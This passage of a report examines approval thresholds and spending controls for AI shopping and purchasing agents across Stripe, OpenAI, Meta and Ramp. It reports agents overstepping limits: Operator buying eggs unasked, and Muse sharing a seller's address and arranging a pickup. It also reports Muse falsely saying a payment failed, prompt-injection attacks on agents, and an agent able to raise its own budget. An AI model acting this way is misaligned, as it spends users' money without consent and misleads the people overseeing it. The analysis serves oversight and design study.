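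However, Link's marketing page *Give your agent a wallet you control* invited customers in October to approve each amount or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". Neither the developer guide nor the customer help page explains how to approve a budget. In late November, Stripe's overview for developers, *Link Agent Wallet*, still described the customer approving each specific purchase. The developer tool has an option to create a request and ask for approval later, but the agent gets no credential until the customer answers.

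Stripe had therefore almost certainly not let ordinary Link customers' agents spend without approval by late November 2026, seven months after launch. The marketing page may describe a small trial, or Stripe may have written it before releasing the feature.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force since October 20, makes customers responsible for approving each spend request "to the extent required", so Stripe could stop requiring approval for purchases under $50 without changing that wording. The technology isn't an obvious obstacle either, since businesses that use Stripe's separate Issuing for agents product can already decide when and how their agents move money.

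A customer who approves a subscription once may already be able to keep paying for it without seeing another approval request. Under the terms, disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments that the customer has already approved. In that case, the seller holds the continuing permission to charge the customer, and the agent's role ends with the first payment.

### How much agents buy through Link

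About 200 agents used Link in October 2026, up from about 70 in September, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. They were a small part of a service with 300 million users. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents, according to New York Times reporting cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is equal to 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping a three-month-old technology and said that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

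Faisal reports that, from that small base, agents' spending rose 95% between the previous Friday and Black Friday and the number of purchases rose 71%, so the average purchase grew by about 14%. A third of the shoppers were using an agent for the first time. Having to approve every purchase has not stopped people from trying agents, although nobody knows how many more would have tried them with a higher threshold.

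Stripe has published a range for purchase size, from $1 to more than $10,000, but no average. The nearest substitute comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention company whose data covers many kinds of agent. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average agent order on its network at $218 this peak season, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

If, for illustration, a review costs $2 and catches 50% of errors, checking a $218 order is worthwhile when the agent gets more than about 1.8% of its purchases wrong. If a review costs only 14 cents' worth of the customer's time and catches 45% of errors, the rate Hossain and colleagues measured, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.14%. A customer who has their phone in hand loses little by checking an order of this size, even when the agent is quite reliable. The case for a higher threshold depends mostly on purchases that are tiny or that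 come up while the customer is away.

No public figures show what share of Link's requests customers approve, refuse or leave to expire, and Stripe has not published an error rate for the agents that use Link. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how many bad purchases the approvals prevent. If Stripe raised the threshold, they also couldn't check whether the agents were reliable enough to justify it.

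### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Link's terms put nearly all of the risk on the customer. Connecting an agent counts as authorizing its purchases, including those that result from bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions, unless Stripe's own technical failure caused the purchase. Stripe also excludes purchases by a connected agent from the protection against unauthorized transactions that US customers otherwise have under their Link account terms.

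Link directs customers' complaints about charges to its own support team, complaints about products to the shop, and complaints about the agent's choices to the company that runs the agent. If a shop doesn't respond within 48 hours, Link will review the case. Stripe decides refunds case by case and generally doesn't give them to customers who change their minds.

Banks have taken a similar position. In November 2026, Michelle reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that large US banks were telling customers they might have to pay for their agents' errors. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who has borrowed your credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorized.

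American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes protection for US cardholders whose agent departs from an instruction they authenticated. It covers the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. The agent must be registered with American Express and send the company the authenticated instruction, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. In spring 2026, American Express described the protection in the future tense and had not published the full terms. By November, Kiplinger was calling American Express the only credit card provider that offered protection against incorrect AI purchases.

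The table applies the two sets of terms to an $80 coffee grinder.

| What goes wrong | Link's terms | American Express's protection |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a burr grinder and the agent buys a blade grinder | The customer pays, and can seek a return or a discretionary refund | American Express pays if the customer has tried to return it |
| The customer asks for "the best" grinder and dislikes the agent's choice | The customer pays, and can seek a return | The claim may fail, because "best" is subjective |
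| Text planted on a web page makes the agent buy something else | The customer pays, since connecting the agent authorized the purchase | Probably covered, because the purchase departs from the instruction |
| The agent is not registered with American Express | No difference, since Link's terms don't depend on registration | No protection beyond the ordinary dispute process |

A customer who adds an American Express card to Link may not get the protection. Link sometimes pays the shop with a separate card that it creates, and Stripe warns that customers then don't receive the benefits of their own card. American Express lists Stripe among the companies supporting its agent program, so the two may connect their systems, but neither company's terms promise this.

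Consumer law also limits how far any contract can shift these losses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, applies to shopping agents, including when they make errors. Providers manage the risk with contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of what the agent did. Link has all three, and its approval screen is the main safeguard against errors.

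### What liability does to the incentive to raise limits

In the earlier example of a firm with a 2% commission, asking for approval costs the firm 0.2% of the price and prevents losses worth 0.5% of the price. The firm therefore gains by asking only if it bears more than 40% of those losses.

On these figures, a firm that bears none of the losses from an agent's mistakes gains by not asking for approval, whatever the error rate. Link's terms put Stripe close to this position. A firm that bears all of the losses, as American Express would for covered errors, gains by asking until the error rate falls below 0.4%, and then has a reason to stop.

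A Link customer has good reason to keep approving purchases, while an American Express customer with full protection would probably welcome a higher limit. American Express therefore needs another way to restrain spending, which its conditions provide. They exclude requests for something "really nice", which encourages customers to give instructions that the company can check afterwards.

American Express asks the customer to approve an intent, which can happen before the agent has found a product, while Link asks for approval of the amount at checkout. American Express, which promises to pay for errors, may therefore allow more unattended buying than Link, which doesn't, because it has a record of what the customer wanted and can compare the purchase with it.

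Despite these incentives, Stripe has reasons to require approval of every purchase. It probably bears more of the losses than the contract suggests. When Link pays a shop with its own card, Stripe buys the goods and the customer owes Stripe the money, so if the customer disputes the charge, Stripe may have to recover the money itself. A fingerprint for each purchase is strong evidence in such a dispute. Stripe also has a reputation to protect with 300 million users, most of whom have never used an agent. These reasons would weaken as agents built longer track records and customers got used to them, which fits Stripe's plan to relax the rule later.

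Link may also slow competition to loosen limits, because Muse, Grok Bot and the other assistants that pay through it all face the same approval rule. None of them can win customers from the others by asking for approval less often unless its maker moves to a more permissive wallet or persuades Stripe to change the rule. Konrad reports that Hill's team has a chat channel with each agent maker and discusses their requests for new capabilities every day, so the makers can easily ask for fewer approvals.

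## ChatGPT, Muse and other consumer assistants that shop

Link only handles the payment, while assistants from other companies find the product and fill the cart. Among these companies, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-documented record of how its assistants ask before they buy. From its first shopping agent in January 2025 to the wallet it launched in November 2026, OpenAI has promised that a person will approve every purchase, which means an approval threshold of zero. With its first two shopping agents, both released in 2025, a purchase waited for approval only if the language model stopped to ask, but the wallet now blocks every payment until the user passes a fingerprint or face check.

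### Operator's confirmations and the eggs

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. Users could have it order groceries or buy event tickets. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. Buying the wrong shoes would only be an annoyance, so Operator could shop for shoes but had to ask the user before completing the order. OpenAI barred it from trading shares because the risk was too high.

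OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before any action that would change something in the world, and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by roughly 90%.

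An agent that asks for confirmation 92% of the time can prevent 90% of the harm only if its user stops about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% with a conventional prompt, and at that rate Operator's confirmations would have prevented about 41% of the harm. The 90% figure therefore seems to apply to very attentive users.

Even with such a user, Operator made enough mistakes to need close supervision. With a 13% error rate, a 90% catch rate and the illustrative review cost of $2, the approval threshold is about $17.

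Two weeks after the launch, Operator spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery without asking. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, had asked it to compare prices, but it ordered a dozen eggs on Instacart, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, according to his column, which the NZ Herald republished. The company was still examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and it promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

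The rule that failed was an instruction in Operator's system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user types anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the prompt, and Willison published the relevant part in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The prompt told the model to get final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions and messages. OpenAI had also trained the model to do this, but nothing outside the model blocked the payment.

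A $50 approval threshold enforced by separate software would also have allowed the egg purchase, which cost less than $50. Fowler hadn't wanted to buy anything. To stop unrequested purchases regardless of price, the software has to hold every payment for human approval.

### Asking more reliably

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model and reran the confirmation test. OpenAI (2025) reported that the agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and every time for financial transactions. But if the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the test's 20 categories, only about 30 were financial transactions, and by the 3/n rule, 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

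An attacker could also target the confirmation step, because a model that follows planted instructions may well skip it. In the same tests, such instructions swayed the new model 20% of the time, down from 23%, not counting the effect of a separate monitor that pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with its research tool, in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* listed booking a trip or a dinner party among its uses. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for approval in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. The two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1% on the same test. OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

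The rate was 100.0% for completing financial transactions and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages. A rate of 99.9% normally takes several hundred trials, so if OpenAI tested payments as heavily, the 100.0% rate for transactions is much better evidence than the result from May.

Within six months, OpenAI had therefore fixed most of what went wrong with the egg purchase, at least in its own tests. But those tests measured whether the agent asked before it bought, not whether it had picked the right thing. Neither of the later system cards updated the figure of 13 errors in 100 prompts, and a sensible approval threshold depends on that error rate.

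Yash Kumar, who worked on Operator at OpenAI, told a writer for AARP, the American organisation for older people, that the early version could do a lot of things, but "it also fails miserably at a lot of things."

### Instant Checkout and its 4% fee

OpenAI tried a simpler design, Instant Checkout, in September 2025. When a user asked a shopping question, ChatGPT showed products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. After tapping it, the user confirmed the order, address and card without leaving the chat. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), users would "explicitly confirm each step", and each payment token would work only for a set amount at a set merchant. The service began with Etsy sellers in the United States and handled one item at a time.

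The model had very little freedom here. It suggested products and passed along the details, but a person had to place the order, so it couldn't repeat the unapproved egg purchase. It could also do little that an ordinary shop page couldn't.

OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that it was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale.

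That fee matters for the argument about competition. If the firm in the earlier example charged 4% instead of 2%, asking for approval would cost it 0.4% of the price in lost sales and prevent losses worth 0.5% of the price. The firm would gain by asking only if it bore more than 80% of those losses. OpenAI kept the confirmation anyway for the six months that Instant Checkout lasted.

### The Visa agreement and the thousandth approval

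On June 10, 2026, Visa announced that it was connecting its payment network to ChatGPT. Unlike Instant Checkout, the arrangement was meant to work at any merchant that accepts Visa. OpenAI would supply the agents, and Visa would authorize payments and watch for fraud. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave an example in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finds and buys a pair.

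Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, three of the controls described at the start. Visa and OpenAI wanted agents to eventually pay without the user checking out by hand each time, but they hadn't yet decided what users would see.

Forestell expected that customers would at first get a notification to approve most purchases. According to Ortutay and Sweet, he thought that once a customer had approved a thousand of them, the agent would ask whether the customer would like it to "just not check".

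This is the clearest statement by a payments executive of how thresholds would rise, and it makes the rise depend on a record of purchases without mistakes. A thousand such purchases would put the error rate below about 0.3%, which supports a threshold of about $1,300 on the illustrative figures. The household that makes eight purchases a month would need more than ten years to reach a thousand, so in practice the offer to raise its threshold would have to come much sooner or rely on other people's records.

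Someone who has approved a thousand purchases also hasn't necessarily checked each one. By then, most people would be glad to stop approving them individually, whether or not the agent had earned their trust, and the company that writes the approval prompt chooses when to offer that option.

Forestell said that Visa would judge disputes much as it does now, by whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. The hard cases are those where both did their part and "something happened in the middle". Visa was changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. Fowler's egg purchase would have been simpler to judge, since he never intended to make it.

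### How ChatGPT Wallet handles a purchase

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. They work in the background on a user's behalf and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On November 13, OpenAI gave them their own way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only adults in the United States with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible American card could use it.

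Suppose a user asks a dot to buy the $80 coffee grinder. The user has already added a card to the wallet, a one-time step. The dot finds the grinder and takes it to the shop's checkout. The user then sees the items and the total, picks which card to charge, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, and neither the shop nor the dot sees the real card. The wallet keeps a record of what the user allowed.

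The order of these steps fixes the weakness that Fowler ran into. A dot that skipped the confirmation couldn't pay, because the token doesn't exist until the user has passed the check. OpenAI no longer needs to test how often the agent asks for confirmation, at least for payments through the wallet.

As with Link, the user may still approve a blade grinder that the dot has mistaken for a burr grinder. Picking a card does not help the user spot the mistake.

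The wallet keeps the rewards and dispute protections of the user's own card, which Link doesn't always do because it sometimes pays with a card it creates. Constantin gives a defective item as an example of an eligible dispute. A working grinder of the wrong type is a harder case, and the record of approval could count against the user.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details, a security check for every purchase, and the card's existing rewards and protections. OpenAI was advertising the approval step as a reason to choose the wallet, so it probably didn't expect customers to resent the interruption.

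At the same launch, OpenAI said it expects users to be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear ...", instead of approving each one (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The parameters would include spending limits, categories of purchase and time periods, and users would approve them in advance with a biometric check. In this report's terms, that is standing authority with a budget. OpenAI gave no date and tied the change to better safeguards, but did not mention an error rate that agents would have to reach first.

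OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, Constantin reports, citing CNBC. It therefore loses no revenue when a user ignores an approval request, and it no longer has the incentive to ask less often that came with Instant Checkout's fee. That incentive would return if OpenAI started charging shops again. Until then, pressure to ask less often would have to come from subscribers leaving for rivals that ask less.

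### Muse, Grok Bot and the hotel room booked twice

Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the same month as OpenAI's dots. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse pays through the Link wallet, so customers approve the total of each purchase even if they have already saved a card. The same is true of Grok Bot, the assistant built on the Grok models, which also uses Link.

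A reporter at The Information found a gap in this protection within days of the launch and described it in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from an automated French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), so some of the finer points may be wrong. The reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica and passed on payment details through a process that involved Chase and Stripe. Muse reported that the transaction had failed and that it had not charged the card, but the payment had gone through. When the reporter showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number from the hotel, but it had made two bookings for the same stay.

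Hotel staff cancelled one of the rooms, which saved the reporter a second bill of a little over $400. The reporter's own check of the card and the hotel's goodwill, rather than Muse's approval step, prevented the loss.

It is unclear whether the reporter approved anything for the second booking, but per-purchase approval could have failed either way. A customer who reads that a payment has failed will reasonably approve another attempt. The approval screen would show the right hotel, dates and price, and the only problem would be that the booking was a duplicate. If the reporter approved nothing, the hotel accepted the booking before taking payment. Many hotels do this, and a wallet that controls payments cannot prevent it.

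A simple safeguard would catch the first kind of error. The wallet has a record of completed payments, so its software, rather than the agent, could list recent payments to the same merchant next to the new request.

### Two years of launches with the same rule

If competition pushed companies to loosen approvals, the effect should be visible in the launches of 2026, when several large firms were competing for the same customers. The table gives the purchase rule at each launch.

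| Launch | Product | What the user did before paying | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Answered a confirmation question in the chat | The model's training and instructions |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | The same | The same |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout | Tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order | The checkout itself |
| April 2026 | Link for agents | Approved each spend request with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey | The wallet |
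| September 2026 | Muse | Approved each total, through Link | The wallet |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Reviewed the order and passed a security check | The wallet and the card networks |

All six had an approval threshold of zero. Over the same period, the method of enforcement got stricter even though agents became far more capable. From the simple cost comparison, one would expect some relaxation by now, at least for a $5 purchase. OpenAI launched its wallet two months after Muse and didn't try to win customers with a looser rule.

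However, the six launches are weaker evidence against the competitive argument than their number suggests. Muse and Grok Bot both depend on Link, so their rules reflect one decision by Stripe. The other four launches are all OpenAI's. Stripe and OpenAI are also business partners that built Instant Checkout together, and they may share a view of what customers will accept.

Companies also have good reason to be strict at launch and loosen later. A bad purchase in the first week makes headlines, as the egg purchase did, and OpenAI limited its wallet to Pro subscribers because it wanted to learn from real use. OpenAI and Stripe both expect customers to approve budgets or conditions in advance, and Visa has described how customers might be offered that option. Companies may start competing to loosen limits only once one of them releases that feature.

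### Where assistants already act more freely

So far, restrictions on agent purchases have loosened outside the approval step. More people can use the agents: according to Fortune, OpenAI opened dots on December 2, 2026, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Agents can also buy in more places. Instant Checkout sold single items from participating merchants, while ChatGPT Wallet is designed to work with websites' existing payment systems. Link's cap on a single purchase also appears to have risen for some customers.

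OpenAI trained its 2025 agents to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts. In testing, Operator's two versions refused 92% and 98% of these, and ChatGPT agent refused 89%. A drop of that size may be a side effect of training rather than a decision to allow more of these tasks.

The wallet may not cover everything a dot can buy. If a dot is logged in to a shop where the user has saved a card, it could in principle place an order without the wallet's token. Whether it asks the user first would then depend on the model, as it did with Operator, although models are now much better at asking.

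Assistants have gained more autonomy over actions that involve no payment. In early 2025, Operator's instructions required final confirmation before making a purchase, sending a message, making an appointment or moving a file. By September 2026, Muse could run a whole negotiation. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how a user named Matt Robb had Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, but Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming.

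Meta began an investigation, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used permission that Robb had already given without realizing how much it allowed. Three weeks later, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) used the incident to ask how much access such agents should have. If Robb had given broad permission at the outset, Muse had standing authority in practice, and the problem was that the conditions were too vague to rule out the visit.

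An approval threshold couldn't have helped, because Robb was selling and no money left his account. But if Muse had messaged a buyer to accept $200 for something worth $300, Robb would have lost $100 without seeing an approval request. An agent can also commit a person by email, for example by accepting a builder's quote.

Payments are easier to guard than messages because they pass through a wallet, a card network and a bank, any of which can require a fingerprint. A message goes straight from the assistant to the recipient, and asking the user to approve every one would make the assistant nearly useless for correspondence. Companies can therefore keep the approval threshold for purchases at zero and still give agents increasing influence over their users' money.

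### Wary customers and shops that block agents

Consumer distrust has probably helped keep approvals in place. Forestell thought most people were comfortable with agents that recommend products, but that letting them buy "just requires a whole different level of trust". In the survey that PYMNTS reported, 56% were willing to let an agent search and 37% to let it pay. Steele adds that customers constantly hear about AI making things up, and that OpenAI has admitted to security breaches by its own models.

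Per-purchase approval lets a company serve people who want help finding a product but won't let an agent authorize the payment. They can use ChatGPT Wallet because the user authorizes each purchase. Based on the survey's figures, a product that only bought unattended would appeal to about a third fewer people. A company can avoid that loss by requiring approval for every purchase by default and making standing authority optional. That seems the most likely next step for both Stripe and OpenAI. The typical user's threshold might then stay at zero for years while the keenest users raised theirs, so the default is more important to watch than the highest setting available.

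Some companies don't let agents in, which in effect sets a customer's limit for that merchant at zero. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse almost as soon as Muse could shop. In the week that ChatGPT Wallet launched, United Airlines announced that it would restrict agents on its website and app, including those that come through travel agencies. Constantin lists the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan among the companies that also block agents.

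Other shops turn agents away by accident, when their firewalls block what looks like a bot or their fraud systems cancel a legitimate order. OpenAI has published a guide to help businesses recognize its agents, and it is working with fraud-prevention firms including Forter, Riskified and Signifyd. Requiring a fresh biometric approval for each order presumably makes this work easier, since the shop can trust that a real customer wanted the purchase that day. Shops would lose some of that reassurance if OpenAI let customers approve purchases weeks ahead.

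Requiring customers' approval doesn't satisfy every retailer. Amazon blocked Muse even though its purchases already needed the customer's consent, so Amazon must have had another objection, perhaps to losing direct contact with its customers. Walmart plans a more welcoming approach, Agent Profiles, with limits that customers set. If Walmart enforces these limits on its own systems, they would apply whichever assistant a customer used, and no assistant's maker could relax them to gain a competitive advantage.

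Blocks also slow the gathering of evidence that would justify higher thresholds. Agents that can't shop at Amazon or book with United build their track records elsewhere, often on smaller and simpler orders. A company that wanted to raise its limits could publish how often customers refuse a purchase and how often they return one they approved. OpenAI's wallet now records every approval, so the company could calculate both figures once enough people have used the wallet.

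## Company agents that spend within a budget

Consumer assistants still ask about every purchase, but some companies already let agents buy without asking. In August 2026, Mercury, a financial platform for entrepreneurs, launched cards that AI agents can use without approval for each transaction. A person creates the card and sets its budget, merchants and categories. The card declines purchases outside those limits, and the agent can't raise its own spending limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had already been giving agents the company's ordinary virtual cards.

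Companies are a cleaner test of the cost comparison than shoppers, because a company that sets its agent's limit pays for both the reviewer's time and the bad purchases. Companies also already have finance staff, budgets and approval rules, and sellers of spending software mostly fit agents into these existing arrangements.

### Ramp's agents inherit an employee's limits

Ramp sells company cards and expense software. An agent connected to Ramp normally acts as the employee who connected it and spends from that employee's "funds", which are budgets with their own limits, permitted merchants and approval rules. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, Ramp issues a card number for each purchase that works once, at one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires within 12 hours. Agents can't use these cards at pharmacies, stockbrokers or betting sites. Ramp doesn't publish the default ceiling,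 and a company that needs a higher one has to file a support ticket.

The language model also receives a set of instructions, Ramp's *Agentic Purchase*, which require the agent to confirm the fund, merchant and amount with its user before it requests a card. The agent must ask again if the price rises more than about 10% above what the user approved. The card itself fails if the shop charges even one cent more than the card's amount. If a user approves a $45 donation and the charity's site adds a $2 fee, the $45 card fails, but the agent may request a new one for $47 without asking, because it only has to ask again above about $49.50.

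The payment network enforces the card's cap, but the confirmation depends on the model following its instructions. The agent writes the reason for each card request, and Ramp's sample reason begins "User approved". The instructions include no step in which Ramp checks this with the user. An agent that skipped the question, as Operator did with the eggs, could therefore buy anything the fund's rules allow. The stated approval threshold is zero, but the one that software enforces may be the fund's whole balance.

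The choice of fund therefore matters. Ramp tells agents to treat broad or administrators' funds as a hazard, because "technical access is not approval", and to stop and ask if no fund suits the purchase. A finance director who connects an agent exposes far more money than a junior employee does. Fund controls also don't necessarily apply to Ramp's early-access wallet for paying other programs directly, according to Ramp's *Payments*.

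Employees request higher limits through an approval process that the finance team designs. Temporary increases expire at the start of the next spending cycle, but increases to one-time limits are permanent, according to Ramp's *Spend requests and spending limit increases*. Expiry is a good way to keep limits from creeping up, because someone has to ask again every cycle. Administrators face no restrictions within Ramp, though Ramp's *User roles overview* describes a setting that controls whether they may approve their own spending.

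Administrators can also let a fund run slightly over its limit. Under Ramp's *Decline Buffers*, a $100 weekly fund with a 10% buffer and $99 already spent will accept a $6 purchase, then decline any others that week unless an administrator raises the limit. Employees see only the $100 limit. The buffer can't exceed $10,000 unless the company sets a different cap. Agents draw on the same funds, so the buffer presumably covers their purchases too.

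### Stripe leaves the rules to the company's own software

Stripe's Issuing product lets a company write code that creates cards for its agents. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives sample limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. A company can also remove its limits "for trusted agents with broad mandates". Like Link's per-transaction cap, the per-purchase limit blocks larger purchases outright.

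A company that wants a person to review large purchases has to build the review process itself. When an agent uses its card, Stripe notifies the company's software and by default waits two seconds for an answer before applying the card's standing rules. That is too short for a person to review a purchase, so the software has to decline the payment and alert a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the agent has to try again.

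Anyone with the company's secret key, a code that authorizes commands to Stripe, can raise a limit. Stripe suggests having agents track their own budgets and, near the limit, alert the cardholder, request an increase or stop buying. When spending reaches 80% of a $500 monthly budget, Stripe's sample code lowers the limit to $400, which stops further purchases. The same command could also raise the limit. A company that gives its purchasing agent the key therefore lets the agent set its own limit, which the Ad Context Protocol forbids.

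An agent on Stripe's system can ask for an exception, as an employee can. It can also ask at any hour and as often as its makers permit, which can quickly tire the person who answers. PYMNTS considers agents less free than employees because an agent's card declines a purchase without letting the agent ask for an exception, which may be true of Mercury's cards.

### A $25,000 purchase against a $20,000 limit

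In Rijo's advertising example, the whole campaign plan is worth $50,000, and the agent may move up to $5,000 between sellers without asking. The agent's purchase limit was $20,000, and a person approved a $25,000 television purchase without raising it. A manager tired of such requests might instead raise the limit to $25,000.

| Response to the $25,000 request | Does a person review that purchase? | Largest purchase the agent can then make alone | Most the agent can spend on the plan without review |
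|---|---|---|---|
| Approve it once | Yes | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Refuse it | Yes | $20,000 | $50,000, in at least three purchases |
| Raise the limit to $25,000 | No | $25,000 | $50,000, in two purchases |

Raising the limit lets the agent commit half the plan's budget in a single purchase and removes the reviewer's requirement for weekly delivery reports. It doesn't increase the total at risk, because the budget already caps that at $50,000.

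With the illustrative 1% error rate and 50% catch rate, a $20,000 threshold makes sense if a review costs $100, which is plausible for an hour of a buyer's time. Reviewing the $25,000 purchase would then prevent an average loss of $125. Raising the limit to skip that review would therefore lose the company $25 on average, unless the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.8% or lower. It would take about 375 purchases without a mistake to show that, and this purchase would add only one to the record.

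If the manager raises the limit by a quarter every time a purchase hits it, five raises take it to about $61,000. That is more than the whole plan, so the threshold no longer stops any purchase. The agent never changes its own limit in this example, but its proposals determine when the limit rises and by how much.

The $5,000 allowance gives the agent another way around the limit. It could buy $20,000 of television advertising and $20,000 from a second seller, then move $5,000 from the second seller to the first. The television seller would end up with $25,000 without either limit triggering a request. A threshold on the cumulative total with each seller would catch this, and Rijo notes that thresholds can work that way.

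The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) has safeguards against unnoticed changes to a plan. Every change creates a new version, and each check refers to one version, so an auditor can tell which rules applied to which purchase. The seller also runs its own check, so a buyer can't skip the step. This part of the protocol is still labeled experimental.

Other advertising systems start from stricter settings. The industry body IAB Tech Lab publishes an open-source buying agent that holds every booking for a person to approve unless the company turns on auto-approval, and that won't propose moving more than 30% of the budget at once, according to Rijo. PubMatic, an advertising platform, puts its own budget thresholds above the buyer's and has approvers confirm with a one-time passcode. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion of advertising a year, doesn't let language models spend and instead uses fixed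 rules that the advertiser writes.

### No public record of limits rising

No independent data show whether companies raise their agents' limits over time. The companies that sell these agents could probably work it out from their own logs, but they mostly publish figures on savings. For example, in a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement*, Ramp claims that customers of its procurement product cut vendor costs by 16% a year and save 46 hours of purchasing work a month.

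According to PYMNTS, Ramp also claims that, across 50,000 businesses, companies using agents to manage expenses saw purchases outside company policy fall by 62% over two years and flagged purchases fall by 60%. No independent study supports these figures, and they could mislead even if accurate. When a company raises a limit from $500 to $600, a $550 purchase stops breaking the rules. Violations can therefore fall because agents buy better or because the company has loosened its limits, and a record of limits would need to show any such loosening.

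The published rules have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. An earlier version of Ramp's overspending buffer excluded funds that several employees share, but the current version includes them, according to Ramp's *Flexible Limits*. In April 2026, version 3.0 of AdCP introduced a setting that lets an agent move unlimited sums between sellers. The same version made mandatory human review harder to switch off by requiring a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval less than 24 hours old, as Rijo reports. These changes don't show which settings companies actually use.

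Ramp's *How to set spending controls for AI agents* advises finance departments to own the approval thresholds, name an employee responsible for each agent, and review every agent's budget quarterly. It also recommends separate thresholds for different kinds of action, such as a first payment to a new supplier. The article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises running agents had at least one agent-related incident in a year, and 35% of those, or about 23% of all the enterprises surveyed, lost money directly. These figures cover every kind of incident, and Ramp uses them to sell spending controls.

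Agents can also cost a company money without buying anything. Ramp reports that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for running their models, has grown 13-fold since January 2025. It warns that an agent stuck in a loop can use up $50,000 before anyone notices. Purchase thresholds don't apply to these costs because they are billed as usage fees. A company could keep its agents' purchase limit at $500 for years while the amount they can waste on tokens multiplies.

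### Claude's shop

The most detailed public account of an AI agent running a business with real money comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office's Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

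The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into discounts and into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

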